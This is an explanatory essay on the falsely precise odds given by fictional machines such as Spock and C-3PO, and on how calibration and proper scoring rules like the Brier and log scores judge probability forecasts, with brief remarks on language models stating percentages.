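# Exact Odds from Fictional Machines, Calibrated Probability, and the Percentages Language Models Give

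## The scenes, and the terms needed to judge them

In science fiction, robots and coolly logical characters often tell the heroes their exact chance of failure, and the heroes usually go ahead and succeed. The two best-known examples are Spock, the half-human science officer of the television series *Star Trek*, and C-3PO, the anxious golden robot of the *Star Wars* films. In their scenes, a good enough calculator can simply read off a probability. Real probabilities are harder to obtain, and weather forecasters, bookmakers and insurers have long had to ask what makes one trustworthy. The same question now applies to language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, which will give a percentage when asked how sure they are.

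Spock's most famous figure comes from "Errand of Mercy", an episode that first aired in March 1967. An enemy army, the Klingons, has occupied the planet Organia while Spock and his captain, Kirk, are there, and the two men decide to attack the Klingon commander's headquarters. According to Memory Alpha's *Errand of Mercy*, Kirk asks for the odds on their getting out just before they take on two guards. "Difficult to be precise, Captain," Spock answers. "I should say approximately 7,824.7 to one." The longer transcript in Scholars Online's *Mr. Spock, Pseudo-scientist* continues the exchange. Kirk repeats the figure as 7,824 to 1, and Spock adds the missing 0.7. When Kirk calls that a pretty close approximation, Spock replies, "I endeavor to be accurate."

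C-3PO gives specific odds three times in the main series of films, by the count in Nerdist's *The Odds Say C-3PO Was Always Making up His Math*. The first two come in *The Empire Strikes Back* (1980). Luke Skywalker has failed to return from a patrol on the ice planet Hoth, and the rebels have to shut the doors of their base for the night. C-3PO announces that the chances of survival are 725 to 1, translating a calculation beeped by another robot, R2-D2. Nerdist gives that figure for the film, but Kasdan and Brackett's screenplay, *The Empire Strikes Back*, has 775 to 1. In the screenplay, C-3PO also starts to take the number back almost at once, assuring Princess Leia that R2-D2 "has been known to make mistakes". Luke lives because Han Solo rides out, finds him and keeps him warm inside a dead animal while putting up a shelter.

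Later Han steers his ship into an asteroid field to shake off four fighters. C-3PO tells him that "the possibility of successfully navigating an asteroid field" is approximately 3,720 to 1. Han replies, "Never tell me the odds!" He gets through, but the fighters do not. The third figure comes from *The Last Jedi* (2017), in which C-3PO tells the pilot Poe Dameron that the odds of finding another way out of an old rebel base on the planet Crait are 15,428 to 1, and they find one.

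### From odds to probabilities

Odds of *n* to 1 against an event mean *n* failures for every success. The event happens once in *n* + 1 tries, so its probability is 1/(*n* + 1). Conversely, an event with probability *p* has odds of (1 − *p*)/*p* to 1 against it. The 1 in *n* + 1 matters for short odds (1 to 1 is 50%, not 100%) but hardly at all for the long odds common in fiction.

| Scene | Odds against | Probability of success |
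| --- | --- | --- |
| Luke's night outdoors on Hoth | 725 to 1 | 1 in 726, about 0.14% |
| The asteroid field | 3,720 to 1 | 1 in 3,721, about 0.027% |
| Kirk and Spock on Organia | 7,824.7 to 1 | 1 in 7,825.7, about 0.013% |
| Another way out on Crait | 15,428 to 1 | 1 in 15,429, about 0.0065% |

Converted to percentages, all four figures round to zero, even though the Crait odds are about 21 times as long as the Hoth odds. Spock's correction from 7,824 to 7,824.7 lowers the chance of escape by only about one in 87 million.

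C-3PO gives the odds of *successfully* navigating the field, and 3,720 to 1 in favor of success would be a probability of 99.97%. Tropedia's *Never Tell Me the Odds*, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling conventions, notes that his sentence literally means near-certain success. Nobody in the audience hears it that way, because a bare "3,720 to 1" sounds like a bookmaker's long shot and the robot is terrified. Kirk's question is similarly ambiguous, since in betting an "odds-on" horse is the favorite. The ambiguity does no harm in a film, but anyone grading the forecast would first have to settle which event the number refers to. The only sensible reading of all four is odds against.

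### The pattern, and some scenes that break it

Tropedia describes a convention in which a clever character announces terrible odds, a determined one presses on regardless, and the success makes statistical analysis look useless. Because people add scenes that fit the convention, the list can't show how often fictional odds are right, but it is decent evidence of what viewers notice. According to TV Tropes' *Ludicrous Precision*, a similar catalogue, fictional robots also give odds with excessive precision, never settling for "pretty darned likely" when they could give a percentage to seven decimal places.

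Fictional heroes beat long odds because the screenwriter knows the ending before choosing the odds, and longer odds make the hero seem braver. Uproxx's *Rogue One is going to fail* gives the example of a Cave of Death. If someone tells the heroes that nobody has ever escaped from it, they will escape, because otherwise the audience would have no reason to watch. Some writers have turned this into a joke. In Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels, according to Tropedia, million-to-one chances come up nine times out of ten, and the characters of *Guards! Guards!* go to great trouble to handicap an archer until his shot is exactly a million to one, but he misses. The decimals are there for effect, as a character in the computer game *Space Quest 6* admits. An automatic co-pilot says he is 97.2 percent certain of reaching the destination, and when the hero asks why only 97.2, he answers that he judged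 it "to sound more hip to our audience than would 100".

"Errand of Mercy" doesn't fit the pattern well. Kirk and Spock reach the commander's office, but then Klingon troops pour in. They are saved by the Organians, who had looked like harmless villagers but turn out to be immensely powerful beings and make every weapon too hot to hold. Spock says afterwards that they beat the odds. Kirk replies that they never had a chance and that "The Organians raided the game." The most famous number in the genre may therefore not have been wrong, and judging Spock or C-3PO fairly would require counting their forecasts across more than one scene.

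In a trailer for *Rogue One* (2016), another *Star Wars* film, the reprogrammed military droid K-2SO gives the heroes' mission "a 97.6 percent chance of failure". That is about 41 to 1 against success, which is less extreme than C-3PO's odds. Logan, in *The Droid in the 'Rogue One' Trailer Is a Liar*, objected that K-2SO never tells anyone where he got the data. TheWrap (2016) listed the line among those missing from the finished film, but according to Looper's *Trailer Moments That Were Nowhere To Be Found In Rogue One*, K-2SO still quotes odds several times in it.

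In a clip that the studio released shortly before the premiere, K-2SO sees that Jyn Erso, a recruit nobody trusts yet, has kept a blaster. He asks his captain whether he wants to know the probability that she will use it against him. "It's high," he says, as Lachenal quotes the line in *K-2SO’s Got a Thing for Probability and Odds Just Like C-3PO*. The line is funny because the audience has learned to expect a precise number. It may also be the most sensible forecast in *Star Wars*, because the captain learns that he should worry and the droid claims no more than he could plausibly know about a near-stranger. The forecast is vague, though, since "high" could mean 60% or 95%.

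In the film *I, Robot* (2004), the detective Del Spooner objects to how a robot acted on its odds, not to their accuracy. He hates robots because one of them saved his life. According to Time's *ROBOT* (2007), it pulled him out of the water and let a little girl drown because it had calculated that he was more likely to survive. A user-written summary on IMDb puts Spooner's chance at 45% and that of the girl, Sarah, at 11%. "11% was more than enough," Spooner says in the film, as quoted by Tropedia. "A human being would've known that."

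Spooner accepts the 11% but objects that the robot treated the two lives as equal and saved the likelier survivor. Choosing Sarah means giving up a 45% chance of saving Spooner for an 11% chance of saving her. On a simple weighing of chances, that makes sense for anyone who values the child's life at more than about 4.1 times the man's (45/11). Plenty of people might, and better arithmetic would not settle whether they should. Spooner's objection is a fair one to a machine that makes decisions, but it does not dispute the machine's probabilities.

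### Precision, accuracy and false precision

The usual complaint about Spock is false precision, which means stating a number more finely than the evidence supports. Precision is how finely a number is specified, for instance how many digits it has. Accuracy is how close the number is to the truth.

Suppose a traveler asks two friends how long the drive to the airport takes. One says 47 minutes and 20 seconds, the other says about an hour, and the drive takes 62 minutes. The first answer was much more precise but much less accurate. It was also falsely precise, because the friend had made the trip only a handful of times and it had taken anywhere from 45 to 75 minutes. If the drive had happened to take exactly 47 minutes and 20 seconds, the answer would have been perfectly accurate but still falsely precise, because nothing the friend knew could have distinguished that second from the ones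 around it. An answer is falsely precise when it is more exact than the evidence supports, even if it turns out to be right.

Spock himself confuses precision with accuracy. When Kirk teases him about precision, he answers that he endeavors to be accurate. The Scholars Online essay criticizes him for this, citing the rule of significant digits, which says that arithmetic can't make information better than it was when it went in. Combining several rough quantities gives a result rougher than any of them. As an invented example, if the escape needed three things to go right and Spock knew the chance of each only to within a factor of two, their product could be off by a factor of eight in either direction. "7,824.7 to 1" could then mean anything from about 1,000 to 1 to about 63,000 to 1, which makes the decimal place and the three digits before it absurd. The essay goes further and says that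 most odds of this kind couldn't be discovered by any rational means in the middle of a military operation.

The essay calls 7,824.7 to 1 *less accurate* than "about 8000 to one" because it suggests more knowledge than Spock has. This is slightly wrong. Suggesting too much knowledge makes the figure falsely precise, but nobody can tell whether it is inaccurate without some idea of the true chance. The essay doubts that even 8,000 is justified and would have had Spock say "Exceedingly poor", which is more or less K-2SO's solution.

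It also makes a broader objection, that a determinate event has no odds because it either happens or it doesn't. That is true once the event is over, but Kirk asked beforehand, when neither man knew the outcome, and a probability can describe that uncertainty. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence. The essay partly accepts this when it calls odds a measure of ignorance. Ignorance comes in degrees, so someone who has scouted the headquarters can reasonably give a different probability from someone who hasn't.

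A round number can be as falsely precise as 7,824.7 to 1, and the problem is harder to spot. One example on TV Tropes is Maggy, the ship's computer in the novel *Hellspark*, who gives a 25% chance for some outcome. When questioned, she admits that she could think of four possibilities and had no data on any of them, so she gave each a quarter. It then turns out that there were more than four.

### Where language models come in

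A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web and from books. At each point the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or piece of a word, and training adjusts its internal settings to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The developers then train it further, with example conversations and graded answers, to act as an assistant. Writing on that scale includes fictional scenes in which someone asks a robot about a risk and the robot gives a number with a decimal point. A model that has learned to continue such scenes might do the same when a user asks how likely something is. This suspicion is reasonable but unproven, because the web also holds weather forecasts, betting columns, medical statistics and essays making fun of Spock, and the later training also shapes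 how an assistant talks. An over-exact percentage from a chatbot could therefore be an imitation of C-3PO or have unrelated causes.

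## Calibration, and the records of Spock and C-3PO

Imitating C-3PO would do a chatbot no harm if C-3PO's odds were good. We can check a forecaster's odds over many forecasts by measuring calibration, the agreement between the probabilities the forecaster states and how often the events happen. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability *p* the forecaster uses, the events given probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time in the long run. The statistician Sharon Lohr uses rain as an example in *Star Wars Characters Who Should Have Been Statisticians. Or Not* (May 2025). It should rain on 40% of the days for which a weather forecaster predicts a 40% chance, and the same should hold for every other percentage.

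Calibration is only part of what makes a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to take an umbrella. That forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to rainy days and dry ones.

### Building a calibration table

Julia Galef, whose book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) includes a count of Spock's predictions, has also published a quiz for readers to measure their own calibration. It has forty questions with two possible answers each, such as whether Julius Caesar or Confucius was born first. The reader picks an answer and marks a confidence level of 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% or 95%. The scale starts just above 50% because anyone who thinks an answer is probably wrong should pick the other one. The reader's score at each confidence level is the percentage of those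 answers that were right. Six right out of ten at the 55% level gives a score of 60%, which is as close to 55% as ten answers can come.

Forecasts of events work the same way. Suppose a starship's navigator writes down 200 forecasts, each before anyone knows the outcome, and later sorts them by the probability stated. The numbers here are invented:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
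| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| 30% | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| 70% | 60 | 41 | 68% |
| 90% | 50 | 37 | 74% |

In each of the first three rows, the number of events that happened is within one of the number the navigator's probabilities imply. In the last row, the probabilities imply 45 events, but only 37 happened. A navigator whose 90% forecasts were well calibrated would get a count that low in about one in a thousand such batches, so this navigator is almost certainly overconfident when it says 90% and should say nearer 75%.

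If a forecaster uses dozens of different percentages, the calibration table has to group them into bands, such as 0 to 10%, because otherwise each row would hold only one or two forecasts. The forecasts also have to be about separate events. Fifty forecasts that a ship will arrive on time from the same voyage all come true or fail together, so they give about as much evidence of calibration as one.

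### One outcome and many

A probability strictly between 0 and 1 allows for both outcomes, so neither can refute it. If C-3PO's figure for the asteroid field was exactly right, Han would still get through 1 time in 3,721. A single case can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, and Spock often makes a 0% forecast by calling something "impossible".

One outcome can still be strong evidence against a forecaster who gives extreme odds, though not against one who says only "probably not." Suppose a viewer mostly trusts C-3PO but allows a 1% chance that his odds are nonsense and that a pilot like Han gets through one time in four. Han's success is about 930 times as likely under the second theory as under the first (1 in 4 compared with 1 in 3,721). The viewer began at 99 to 1 in C-3PO's favor and should end at about 9 to 1 against him.

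Milder forecasts take a longer record to check. If a forecaster keeps saying 70% when the true figure is 60%, ten outcomes will hardly reveal the error, because the expected number of successes only drops from seven to six. Over 1,000 separate forecasts of 70%, a calibrated forecaster would see 700 successes, give or take about 30. A total of 600 would leave no reasonable doubt that 70% was too high.

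### Galef's count of Spock's predictions

Galef searched all the transcripts of *Star Trek* episodes and films that she could find for words Spock would use in a prediction, such as "odds", "probability", "chance", "definitely" and "probably", and noted whether each prediction came true. Her count became famous for finding that when Spock called an outcome impossible, it happened 83% of the time, as Jackson reports in *Expert says Spock is a 'caricature' of rationality*.

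Galef also found that the surer Spock was that something would happen, such as the ship crashing or the crew finding survivors, the less likely it was to happen, while the things he doubted tended to happen. If he knew nothing, his confidence would have no relation to the outcomes. A listener who reversed his forecasts would do rather well, so on this count he has some resolution but very poor calibration.

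Jackson gives the 83% without the number of cases behind it. There must be at least six, because five out of six is the smallest sample that produces 83%. With only six cases, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from roughly 36% to over 99%. Even six would be enough to show that Spock's forecasts were badly calibrated, if the cases were a fair sample of them. If we generously read "impossible" as a 1% chance, five or more of six such events would happen about once in 1.7 billion tries.

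A word search misses flat predictions that contain none of the chosen words, like "we will crash". Someone also has to decide what counts as coming true, and the Organians' rescue in "Errand of Mercy" is hard to judge. A character who looks at a sensor reading and says "impossible" is often expressing surprise at something that has already happened, and any such lines in the tally would raise the 83%.

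Spock still compares badly with ordinary people. They are badly overconfident, but they are wrong less often as their confidence rises, while he is wrong more often. According to *Probability and Predictions*, an introduction to the subject, people who say they are 99% sure of the answer to a trivia question are wrong about 20% of the time. Those who put their chance of error at 1 in 100,000 are wrong 15% of the time, and those who put it at one in a million are wrong 5% of the time, which is 50,000 times as often as they estimate.

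### Lohr's verdict on C-3PO

Lohr applies the same test to C-3PO in the first six *Star Wars* episodes. She lists three events that he calls highly probable: destruction in the asteroid field, death in an attack on an Imperial Star Destroyer (an enemy warship), and death during a night outdoors on Hoth. None of them happens, and she says his predictions also fail in other *Star Wars* books and films. She concludes that C-3PO "may be one of the worst calibrated forecasters in the galaxy". She also asks where he got his data, a problem that would remain even if his record were better.

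Three cases would normally be far too few for a calibration table, but C-3PO's odds are so extreme that a few are enough. The films give exact figures for Hoth, the asteroid field and the way out on Crait, and the unlikely outcome happened all three times. If the figures were right and the events independent, the chance of all three happening would be 1/726 × 1/3,721 × 1/15,429, or about 1 in 42 billion. Leaving out the Hoth figure, which came from R2-D2, still gives about 1 in 57 million. Scoring rules can measure how bad each miss was, but C-3PO's calibration already looks very poor, provided that the films show a fair sample of his forecasts.

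### The forecasts that never reach the screen

*In Defence of Spock*, a tongue-in-cheek essay, argues that the sample is biased. Television shows the surprises, and nobody makes an episode about something that Spock correctly judged unlikely and that didn't happen. The essay cites Berkson's paradox, in which the way cases are selected for a sample creates a relationship that does not exist in the full set.

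The joke contains a serious statistical argument, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated science officer rules out 1,000 events, each with 99% confidence. Ten of them happen anyway, as expected, and 990 don't. The scripts use all ten surprises, because surprises make good stories, but only two of the 990 correct predictions. Viewers see twelve cases, and the officer is wrong in ten of them, or 83%. A true error rate of 1% becomes Galef's figure only if a surprise is 495 times as likely as a correct prediction to reach the screen (10 in 10 against 2 in 990). That ratio is large but plausible, because a scriptwriter has almost no reason to show Spock being right about a routine matter.

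The same mechanism can produce the backwards confidence. The officer might also give 1,000 events a 99% chance and another 1,000 a 50% chance. Neither outcome of a 50% forecast is surprising, so the scripts show both equally often.

| Chance the officer gives | What happens in 1,000 cases | What the scripts show | How often viewers see the event happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 happen, 990 don't | 10 happen, 2 don't | 83% |
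| 50% | 500 happen, 500 don't | 6 happen, 6 don't | 50% |
| 99% | 990 happen, 10 don't | 2 happen, 10 don't | 17% |

A viewer who tallied these 36 scenes would find that the officer's confidence was inversely related to the outcomes, even though the officer made no mistakes. Careful counting can't correct this, because the writers had already selected what to show on screen before Galef began.

The public may hear about real experts' failures in a similar way. The blog Slate Star Codex cites science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's First Law, a rule of thumb that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and describes the pattern as consistent throughout history. But people retell stories of experts who ruled out something that later worked, and hardly anyone lists the perpetual-motion machines that experts correctly dismissed.

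The selection argument works much better for some forecasts than for others. Between episodes, Spock could easily have been right hundreds of times in ruling out an equipment fault or a ship in the area, but not in predicting his own death. For each escape at 7,824.7 to 1, a calibrated Spock needs more than 7,800 failed attempts, and he and Kirk would not have lived through the first few. A defender could reply that thousands of other crews heard similar odds and died, and that television follows the one that got lucky. That might explain one escape, but a second at the same odds would take about 61 million crews, and C-3PO's three successes would take about 42 billion robots.

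This also weakens the essay's opening argument, that Spock can't have been incompetent because the *Enterprise* survived so many hazards. When he said that the crew would almost certainly die, their survival counts against him. Their survival supports him only when his advice kept the ship out of danger, and in those cases nobody learned whether the danger was as great as he thought.

### What the commenters replied

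One commenter replied to the essay that predictions are not equally important. The commenter imagines someone who predicts 365 sunrises and one asteroid impact in the coming year. If the impact doesn't happen, 99.7% of the predictions were correct, but the person is still a terrible forecaster. The forecasts shown on screen are the ones lives depend on, so they should count most in judging Spock.

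In a calibration table, many easy successes can hide a failure that matters. If the person had been 99% sure of everything, one miss in 366 would look slightly underconfident. A separate table for the dangerous cases fixes this, but only if someone chooses those cases by how much was at stake beforehand. Scriptwriters choose scenes partly by how things turn out, so counting only the dramatic scenes brings back the selection problem.

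The other reply is that Kirk regularly overrules Spock, even when Spock claims to be almost perfectly certain. On this view, the ship survives because Spock is good at the rest of his job and Kirk ignores his estimates of things like the chance of escaping from a black hole. Kirk's willingness to overrule him is too informal a test to settle anything alone, but Kirk does have one advantage over the audience.

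He has served with Spock between episodes and has seen the routine successes too, so his distrust is based on the full record. *Spock vs Holmes* (2021), a physician's essay on the two characters, similarly argues that a good captain who believed such odds would never gamble his crew's lives on them. But a captain may take a terrible chance when every alternative is worse, and on Organia Kirk himself asked for the odds.

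### The character and the writers

We can identify some of Spock's mistakes without counting outcomes. *Why Spock Is Not Rational* retells a scene in which Spock expects a group of aliens to respond to the crew with respect, but they respond with anger. When McCoy, the ship's doctor, blames him, Spock says he is "not responsible for their unpredictability". McCoy answers that anyone with feeling could have predicted their anger. Spock already had plenty of evidence that these aliens were emotional, so his forecast was poor given what he knew at the time, even if he made many better ones off screen.

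Spock doesn't learn from such mistakes either. Galef, as Jackson quotes her, says that he shrugs and decides that the world failed to behave as it should have. Quillette's *The Scout Mindset* (2021), a review of her book, also criticizes him for never re-evaluating his powers of deduction. This is a serious weakness in a forecaster, because calibration is fairly easy to improve. Spock has had years of missions with humans to learn from, while Galef writes that a couple of hours of practice make most people very well calibrated within a single domain, such as trivia.

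The character on screen is therefore overconfident and slow to learn. Any forecasts he makes off screen wouldn't make his odds on the crew's survival better calibrated. There is no answer to whether he is good at routine predictions, because nobody wrote those scenes.

The count is firmer evidence about the writers, because it covers the predictions they chose to write. Galef thinks they made Spock a straw man, a weak version of reason that the show could defeat to prove that logic isn't so great. *Spock vs Holmes* offers another explanation, that a precise and frightening number is an easy way to create tension. Both explanations could be true, but the second doesn't require the writers to be hostile to logic. It also explains why the odds stopped creating tension. The essay's author stopped worrying when Spock said the odds were bad, because he was always wrong about them, and suggests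 that they would have been frightening if he had usually been right.

That is hard to arrange for the lead characters of a weekly series, who have to be alive for the next episode. The writers could have let Spock be right about missions that fail or ships that are lost, or had him give the crew better odds. Marginal Revolution's *How rational was Spock?* raises the question of whether he is more rational in the films than on television. Splitting Galef's tally between film and television would test that, and there is some reason to expect a difference, since a film can more easily kill off a main character.

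## Scoring rules: what a wrong forecast costs

A tally like Galef's counts a confident miss the same as a hesitant one. A scoring rule combines the stated probability with the outcome, so when an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1 chance in 15,429 scores worse than one who gave it 40%. Some authors define the score as a reward and others as a penalty. When it is a penalty, lower scores are better and zero is perfect.

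### The Brier score and the log score

The older of the two common rules comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading systems tempted forecasters to say whatever would score well, which was often easier to work out than the weather. In its modern form, his remedy is:

Brier penalty = (*p* − *y*)²

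Here *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Brier's own version also added the squared error for "no rain", which doubles every score.

The logarithmic score, or log score, uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

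log penalty = −log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, the logarithmic penalty is −log₂ *p* bits if the event happens and −log₂(1 − *p*) bits if it doesn't. The penalty is 1 bit when the forecaster gave the actual outcome 50%, and each halving of that probability adds another bit. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* treats the penalty as the amount the forecaster still had to learn. A weatherman who gives rain a 25% chance learns 2 bits if it rains but only about 0.4 if it doesn't, because he mostly expected a dry day.

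### Why honesty gets the best score

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating something other than their real belief. They call it strictly proper if stating anything else makes the expected score worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of this requirement.

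Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but states *p*. The Brier penalty will be (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected penalty is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster controls only *p*, which appears only in (*p* − *q*)². That term is smallest, at zero, when *p* = *q*.

The expected log penalty is:

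−*q* log₂ *p* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to *p* is proportional to (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)). It is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above *q*, so the expected penalty is again lowest at *p* = *q*.

Plain absolute error, |*p* − *y*|, looks just as reasonable but fails. Its expected value is *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, which simplifies to *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*. This is a straight line in *p*, so its lowest point is at one end. As Brehmer and Gneiting note in *Properization* (2018), the best report is 0% for anyone whose belief is below one half and 100% for anyone whose belief is above it. For a forecaster who really believes 70%, the expected penalties are:

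| Stated probability | Absolute error | Brier | Log (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Under absolute error, a forecaster gets the best expected score by rounding any probability above 50% up to 100% and any below 50% down to 0%. A robot trying to minimize this error would therefore call every long shot impossible instead of giving odds like "3,720 to 1".

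Counting how often a forecaster is on the right side of 50% has a milder fault. This rule doesn't penalize honesty, but it doesn't reward it either, because 51% and 99% get the same mark.

The proofs also assume that forecasters care only about their average score. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, cites an earlier calculation in which a risk-averse forecaster who believed an event was 90% likely did best under the Brier rule by reporting about 64%. Bickel's own calculations suggest that the distortion is usually minor, and smallest for the log rule.

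### C-3PO's penalties

All three of C-3PO's exact figures were for escapes that succeeded, so each penalty depends on the small probability he gave to success.

| Forecast | Chance given to success | Brier | Log (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luke's night on Hoth | 1 in 726 | 0.9972 | 9.5 |
| The asteroid field | 1 in 3,721 | 0.9995 | 11.9 |
| Another way out on Crait | 1 in 15,429 | 0.9999 | 13.9 |
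| C-3PO overall | | mean 0.999 | total 35.3 |
| Saying 50% each time | 1 in 2 | mean 0.25 | total 3 |

C-3PO's Brier score is close to 1, the worst possible. His 35.3 bits are about as surprising as a fair coin landing heads 35 times in a row. Without R2-D2's Hoth figure, the total is still 25.8 bits, against 2 bits.

Enough correct predictions of failure would make up for C-3PO's poor record, and there may have been many if the films mostly show surprises. Each time the heroes failed at such odds, his penalty would grow by almost nothing, while someone saying 50% would add 0.25 under the Brier rule or 1 bit under the log rule. Nine such failures would bring his Brier total below that of the person saying 50%, but he would need 33 under the log rule. Always saying 50% is a very low standard to beat under either rule.

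The log total of 35.3 bits is the product of C-3PO's three probabilities on a log scale, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. In a popular calculation, Nerdist multiplied his three odds and got 41,609,316,000 to 1 against all three escapes. This is slightly wrong, because the numbers to multiply are probabilities. For example, the odds against heads on one coin flip are 1 to 1, and multiplying the odds for two flips gives 1 to 1 again, but the odds against two heads are 3 to 1. Multiplying C-3PO's probabilities, as before, gives about 1 in 41.7 billion. The two answers differ by less than 0.2% because his odds are so long.

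Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that the events are independent, so that Luke's survival on Hoth gives no information about Han's chances among the asteroids. If the Force protects this group of friends, three escapes are much less surprising than the product suggests. Nerdist dismisses that defense with a line from the films, that the Force doesn't work that way.

The defense wouldn't help C-3PO much, because he gave each figure after seeing how the earlier dangers had turned out. If he had taken those outcomes into account, the product of his figures would be his probability for the whole run, even if the dangers weren't independent. A forecaster who noticed his friends surviving against the odds should have started giving them better chances, but C-3PO gave them a lower chance each time.

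### What the Brier score is made of

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, we sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability, as in a calibration table. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. (Most papers call this "reliability", although higher is worse.) Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the base rate, which is the share of all the events that happened. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. It depends only on the events and is largest when half of them happen.

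In the invented example of the starship navigator, 97 of the 200 forecast events happened, so the base rate was 48.5% and the uncertainty was 0.2498. The calibration error was 0.0067 and the resolution 0.0665, which gives a Brier score of 0.1900. Nearly all the calibration error came from the overconfident 90% forecasts. If the navigator had said 74% for those, its score would have improved only to 0.1836. Its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones lowered the score about ten times as much as its overconfidence raised it.

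The town forecaster who always gives the base rate of 30% has no calibration error and no resolution, so the Brier score is just the uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Gneiting and Raftery describe base-rate forecasts as calibrated by construction. A forecaster can make them without checking the day's weather.

Brier worked through ten actual forecasts from a period when it rained three times. Always saying 30% would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, where lower is better, while the real forecaster scored 0.19. A calibration table can't show this advantage on its own, because a constant forecast at the right base rate would look perfectly calibrated.

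The base-rate score is therefore a natural minimum standard. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if it beats that score, which requires its resolution to exceed its calibration error. People can fail this test even when they know something. In an experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Half the images did, so the uncertainty was 0.25.

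One group began with an average calibration error of about 0.063 and a resolution of about 0.058. Its members classified about 70% of the cells correctly, but they were so overconfident that, on those averages, the group would have scored slightly better by answering 50% to every image. After practicing alongside an AI that gave cautious probabilities, they took a test without it, and their calibration error fell to about 0.041. Their resolution rose slightly, but not clearly more than in the groups that saw other versions of the AI's output.

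The split can also measure backwards confidence, like Spock's in Galef's count. If a forecaster says 10% for events that happen 90% of the time, and 90% for an equal number that happen 10% of the time, the resolution is a respectable 0.16, but the calibration error is 0.64 and the Brier score is 0.73. Swapping the two percentages removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score to 0.09.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends Murphy's result to every proper score, so the average log penalty splits the same way.

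### The cost of saying "impossible"

Under the log rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives a penalty of −log₂ 0, which is infinite. The same is true of giving 100% to an event that doesn't happen. After one such forecast, the forecaster's average penalty stays infinite no matter how good the later forecasts are. Anyone who thinks an event has even a tiny chance therefore has an infinite expected penalty for saying 0%.

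If Spock's "impossible" means 0%, a single miss makes his total penalty infinite. If we read it as 1%, as before, each miss adds 6.6 bits. Five misses in six forecasts, the smallest record that fits Galef's 83%, would give him a total of about 33 bits, while saying 50% each time would give him 6.

A forecaster can avoid an infinite penalty by giving unlikely events a tiny chance instead of zero. McCutcheon points out that a forecaster who gives an event a one-in-a-trillion chance loses only about 40 bits if it happens and practically nothing if it doesn't. Rounding can bring the infinite penalty back, however. Rounded to a whole percentage, the chance C-3PO gives Luke of surviving on Hoth is 0%, which raises the penalty from 9.5 bits to infinity. Forecasters who want whole percentages can avoid this by rounding such figures up to 1%.

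People who run scoring systems often want to limit the penalty for a wrong forecast, for instance by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, proves that this makes the log rule improper. Suppose C-3PO believes the ship has a 1 in 3,721 chance of getting through. If it gets through, his penalty is about 10 bits whether he said 1 in 3,721 or zero, since both count as 0.001. If it is destroyed, zero scores very slightly better, so he has a reason to say zero even though he believes the ship has a chance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a different rule that remains proper while giving a stated zero a large but finite penalty.

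### Brier or log?

Many other rules are also proper. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. The choice also matters when developers use the rules as training rewards. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) got differently calibrated models from different proper rules.

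The main dispute is over small probabilities. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, imagines an event that happens one time in ten and two forecasters, one who always says 0% and one who always says 25%. The Brier score favors the one who says 0%, because 0 is closer to 0.1 than 0.25 is. Jewson finds this absurd, since that forecaster rules out something that repeatedly happens, and thinks meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. A forecast of 10% would beat both, so his example is consistent with the proof that the score is proper. His objection is to how the score ranks two wrong forecasts, and I think most people would agree with him on that.

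The economist Reinhard Selten argued against the log rule. McCutcheon quotes his complaint that the rule makes it "an unforgivable sin" to wrongly call a very improbable event impossible. Selten also thought the rule too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, since there is usually no good theoretical reason to choose 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 10 billion. If the event happens, the penalties for those two forecasts are 17 and 33 bits, so an arbitrary choice between them can decide a whole contest.

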